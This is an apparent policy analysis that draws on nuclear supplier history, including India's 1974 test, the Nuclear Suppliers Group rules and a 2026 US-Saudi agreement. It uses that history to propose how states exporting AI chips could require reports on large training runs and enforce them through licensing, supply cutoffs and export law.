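In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use them for peaceful purposes. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from the reactor and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Canada had warned India that it did not read the pledge as allowing such explosions, but the text did not rule out India's reading.

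Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but India kept the reactor and the plutonium. The United States also had trouble applying pressure. After Congress tightened the law in 1978, American fuel shipments to the US-built reactors at Tarapur stopped, but France took over as supplier in the early 1980s.

The test led seven supplier states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, to meet in London in 1975, and their meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to the group's own history, published by the IAEA as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the explosion showed that technology transferred for peaceful purposes could be misused. The guidelines that followed in 1978 closed the gap in wording, so recipients now have to rule out uses that would result in "any nuclear explosive device", whatever they call it.

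A pledge to use accelerators only for "civilian" or "commercial" purposes would have the same weakness as India's pledge. A company could train a model for ordinary customers and later sell it to an army. A promise not to train "frontier" models would be no better, because the meaning of "frontier" changes as models improve and a developer could describe a large run as fine-tuning. An enforceable pledge needs a numerical limit on computing operations and rules for counting them, including whether fine-tuning and generating training data count.

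### The exception for India

In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group began requiring states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities before they could receive new supply. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept part of its nuclear program outside safeguards, so the rule shut it out of most nuclear trade. India held nuclear tests again in May 1998, and Pakistan held its own that month. The group met that October and reaffirmed its guidelines.

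In September 2008, after lobbying by the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the safeguards condition. Congress approved a US–India agreement the following month, and in 2010 the United States consented to India reprocessing fuel.

In return for the exemption, India placed more of its civilian reactors under IAEA safeguards and signed an Additional Protocol, although the Arms Control Association (2026) notes that critics consider it a weak version. The Bush administration had argued that the deal would lead to sales of American reactors, but no US company has sold one to India since.

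India regained access to foreign nuclear goods after 34 years without giving up its weapons. Other large buyers could conclude that they too can wait out a rule. A chip exporter will face similar pressure from countries it wants as allies or customers. If it makes an exception, it should at least get specific information in exchange, such as reports on every large data center, because it would learn nothing about training from a vague promise of closer partnership.

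### The suppliers' common rules

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has five rules that would matter most for chips. The last column is an illustration.

| Rule | Nuclear version | Possible chip version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger list | Material, and equipment specially designed or prepared for nuclear use | Accelerators above a set TPP |
| Condition of supply | IAEA safeguards on all current and future peaceful nuclear activities | Reports from all large data centers, whoever supplied their chips |
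| Retransfer | The next recipient gives the same assurances, and the most sensitive items need the supplier's consent | The next owner accepts the same reporting duties |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | Extra criteria for the recipient | Extra criteria for clusters that could train a frontier model |
| Denials | Members tell one another about refusals | Exporters share the names of refused buyers |

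The condition of supply is the most useful for detecting training. If an exporter asked only about its own chips, a developer could train a model on another supplier's and still report accurately.

Under the 2011 rules on enrichment and reprocessing, the recipient should be a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in full compliance, with no unresolved serious breach of safeguards. It should also follow the group's guidelines and have an agreement with the supplier that includes permanent safeguards. An Additional Protocol should be in force, although a regional accounting system approved by the IAEA's board, like the one Argentina and Brazil have, can take its place for the time being.

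Suppliers of enrichment plants should also seek a binding promise from the recipient not to enrich uranium above 20%, and should avoid handing over designs that would let the recipient build another plant. A chip-exporting state could go further by having its own companies run the largest clusters abroad and rent them out. It would still need a right to see the companies' records, but it could enforce that right at home.

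Suppliers share their denials to stop a buyer from going from one supplier to the next. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this a "no undercut" policy. For dual-use goods, a member is supposed to consult the government that refused a sale before approving a similar one, but it can still approve the sale afterward.

### Consensus and voluntary rules

Because the guidelines are voluntary, the group cannot compel its members to do anything. Changing the guidelines requires unanimous consent, so any one of the 48 members, which include Russia and China, can block an update. The group was inactive from 1978 to 1991, although its guidelines stayed in place.

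If the IAEA's board finds that a state has violated its safeguards obligations, the suppliers are to meet within a month, compare policies and decide on a response. They support suspending transfers, but each government decides for itself whether to do so. A month is quick for nuclear diplomacy, but it is a third of the length of a 90-day training run.

Many importing states also question the group's legitimacy. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) describes developing countries' complaint that export controls infringe their right to peaceful nuclear technology. China, itself a member of the group, submitted three UN resolutions on the subject, which the General Assembly adopted in 2021, 2022 and 2024 with growing support. A chip suppliers' group would probably face stronger objections, because no treaty like the Non-Proliferation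 Treaty commits importers to limits on AI.

### The terms Saudi Arabia obtained

The United States negotiated with Saudi Arabia for more than a decade. Earlier talks stalled because the Saudis would not accept an Additional Protocol or give up enrichment and reprocessing. The agreement signed in July 2026 requires neither. It makes enrichment of uranium covered by the agreement possible after a two-year joint study, at first up to 5% and later perhaps up to 20%.

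These are unusual concessions, though fewer than some critics suggest. Only two of the 26 US agreements in force, those with the UAE and Taiwan, meet the "gold standard" of no enrichment or reprocessing plus an Additional Protocol (Menton 2026, *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*). Dropping the protocol is the larger departure, because Washington has demanded one since the George W. Bush administration, and of its current partners only Argentina and Brazil lack one.

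Competition was a large part of the case for the deal. Saudi Arabia had sought bids for its first two power reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. On December 8, 2026, the Senate voted 50 to 49 to block a resolution against the deal (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*). Supporters argued that Saudi Arabia would otherwise turn to China. "We want them to do this with us," said Jim Risch, the Republican chair of the Foreign Relations Committee.

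The argument is stronger for reactors than for enrichment. Russia and China are eager to sell reactors and have usually asked for fewer assurances. But the Arms Control Association notes that neither has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, and that the 2011 rules discourage both from doing so. Russia also prefers to sell fuel for a reactor's whole life, which gives it a commercial reason not to help customers make their own fuel. The United States may therefore have conceded more on enrichment than its rivals were offering.

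Diplomacy probably mattered as well. In *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement*, a paper for the advocacy group J Street, Gavito (2026) sees the deal as an attempt to shore up relations with Gulf allies after the conflict with Iran. She groups it with a recent decision to loosen controls on sensitive technology for the UAE.

Saudi Arabia promised the United States that it would work with "qualified suppliers", a list meant to favor American companies, and a confidential side letter reportedly covers exclusivity. If the promise holds, American companies will supply more of the Saudi program, and a US threat to withdraw would carry more weight. But more permissive terms for one customer can spread to others. The UAE's agreement, for example, allows it to seek a revision if a neighbor obtains such terms.

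The agreement's future is unsettled. AGSI reports that the White House insists cooperation will proceed only if Saudi Arabia joins the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel. The agreement itself doesn't mention the accords. The Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, plan to return to the issue.

### What a chip exporter can withhold

A power reactor can run for 60 years and usually needs new fuel every year or two, so its supplier has dozens of chances to ask for a missing report before delivering more. An accelerator needs only electricity after installation, and its owner may replace it within about five years. The exporter therefore has most of its leverage before delivery, and any leverage afterward depends on what else the owner will want from it.

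**Future supply** matters most. Suppose a host state has enough chips to complete a frontier training run in 90 days, and the computing such a run needs doubles every year. If the exporter cuts off supply, a frontier run on the same chips will take 180 days after one year and 720 days after three. The host state could still train useful models, but it would fall steadily behind. The threat of a cutoff is strongest while a data center is still growing and becomes weak once its operator has all the chips it wants.

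**Repairs** give the exporter less influence. In the model quarterly report, a site with 20,000 H100s had 300 failures in 90 days. At that rate, and without replacements, it would still have about 16,700 working chips after three years. A large cluster would become harder to run without spare parts, but a developer could finish many training runs first.

**Software** falls somewhere in between. Accelerators depend on drivers and libraries that the chip designer updates, and new models may need the latest versions. But an operator can keep using old software or get copies through an intermediary. Buyers in China evidently find smuggled chips worth having even without official support.

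None of these measures would stop a run already in progress. They can, however, make it costly to refuse a report. An agreement could set out the response in advance, as in this illustration:

| Breach | Response |
|---|---|
| A report is 15 days late | The exporter asks the host government for an explanation |
| A report is 30 days late, or an operator turns an auditor away | The exporter pauses new chip licenses for that operator |
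| The host government blocks a follow-up visit, or the exporter finds an undeclared run | The exporter pauses licenses for the whole country |
| The host government does not resolve the breach within 90 days | The exporter ends supply and support, and may demand the chips back |

The first steps are small enough that an exporter might take them. Nuclear law has no similar series of steps for missing reports, which may help explain why American officials seldom pressed partners for inventory figures. Pausing licenses for one operator also avoids punishing a whole country for one company's refusal.

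### Switching chips off from a distance

A remote switch could give an exporter leverage over chips it has already delivered. In one version, each accelerator would need a digitally signed license that expired after a set time or number of operations. If the host state stopped reporting, the exporter would not renew the license, and the chip would stop or slow down. The guarantee processor that Aarne and Petrie propose could in principle enforce these limits.

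This remains a proposal. Nvidia says its location software cannot disable a chip, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology (Tang and Tran, 2026).

The security objection is serious because anyone who stole the signing key or found a flaw in the mechanism might be able to disable thousands of data centers. A host government would also worry that the exporter might use the switch in an unrelated dispute over trade or foreign policy. A hospital could lose its AI service because a developer using the same data center had failed to report a training run. Designers could reduce this last danger by limiting how many chips can work together instead of stopping them, but the exporter would still control part of another country's infrastructure.

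Even the suspicion that a chip contains a switch can affect sales. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied installing. Tang and Tran warn that extra monitoring and conditions can push a country toward its own chips and shorten the period in which American companies have influence. A switch is a poor basis for a reporting system in the near future, because existing chips lack one and adding it to new chips might drive away buyers.

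### How much competition Huawei offers

The strength of a threat to withhold future chips depends on how soon the buyer could replace them. China does not yet look like a full alternative supplier for large training runs. Researchers cited by Tang and Tran estimated that the US policy announced in January 2026 would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable accelerators that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. Chinese developers are short of computing power, so few of the Chinese-made chips are likely to be available for export.

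The chips also differ in quality. Tang and Tran say the H200 still has an advantage over Huawei's Ascend chips in software, energy efficiency and connecting many chips, all of which matter for large training runs. They add that the gap narrows in carefully optimized Chinese systems. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are more powerful than the H200.

Serving chatbot users depends less than training does on connecting thousands of chips, so a host state that mainly wants chatbots could probably turn to Huawei sooner than one that wants to train frontier models. This helps an exporter that asks only about large training runs, because the customers it most wants information from have the fewest alternatives. The advantage may not last, since Beijing has reportedly made some approvals of foreign chips conditional on buying Chinese ones, which gives Huawei a guaranteed market while it improves.

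### Reaching chips made outside the United States

The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to American-designed accelerators that never pass through the United States. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* explains that the rule can cover a foreign-made item if it is a direct product of American technology or software, or if the factory that made it used equipment that is itself such a product.

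Suppose an American company designs a chip with American software, a factory in Taiwan makes it, and a distributor in Singapore sells it to a data center in Malaysia. The chip has never been in the United States, but the sale may still need a US license. The license requirement can also apply to a chip designed by a foreign company, if the factory used American equipment and the chip is either in a controlled category or going to a restricted customer.

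The chip rule resembles the "produced through the use of" clause in nuclear agreements, since both apply conditions on a tool to what is made with it. But nuclear partners have agreed to that clause, while the United States applies the chip rule to foreign companies without their governments' consent.

The rule can also hinder a rival supplier. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to design or make them. The warning may deter companies that do business with the United States, but it is less likely to deter a Chinese state company. Its legal basis will also weaken as China replaces American tools with its own.

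The United States also needs the cooperation of the other countries that control parts of the supply chain. These include Taiwan; the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes chip-printing machines; South Korea, which makes much of the accelerators' high-speed memory; and Japan, which supplies other essential equipment and materials. If one of these countries sold freely to a host state or to its Chinese suppliers, an American cutoff would gradually lose its effect.

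These governments have some of the necessary powers. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan each imposed license requirements on chipmaking equipment under their own laws. But CSIS found that no ally has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and that their controls on particular foreign companies are much weaker than the US Entity List. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the international body for dual-use goods, is too slow to help because it works by consensus, Russia is a member, and adding an item to its lists can take up to three years.

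A separate group of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could act faster than the 48 nuclear suppliers, but it would exclude China, so its members could not expect China to respect their refusals to sell. They could agree to sell large quantities of accelerators or chipmaking equipment only to countries whose governments report large training runs, and to share those reports and their refusals with each other. Members would then notice if a developer turned away by one of them got the same chips from another.
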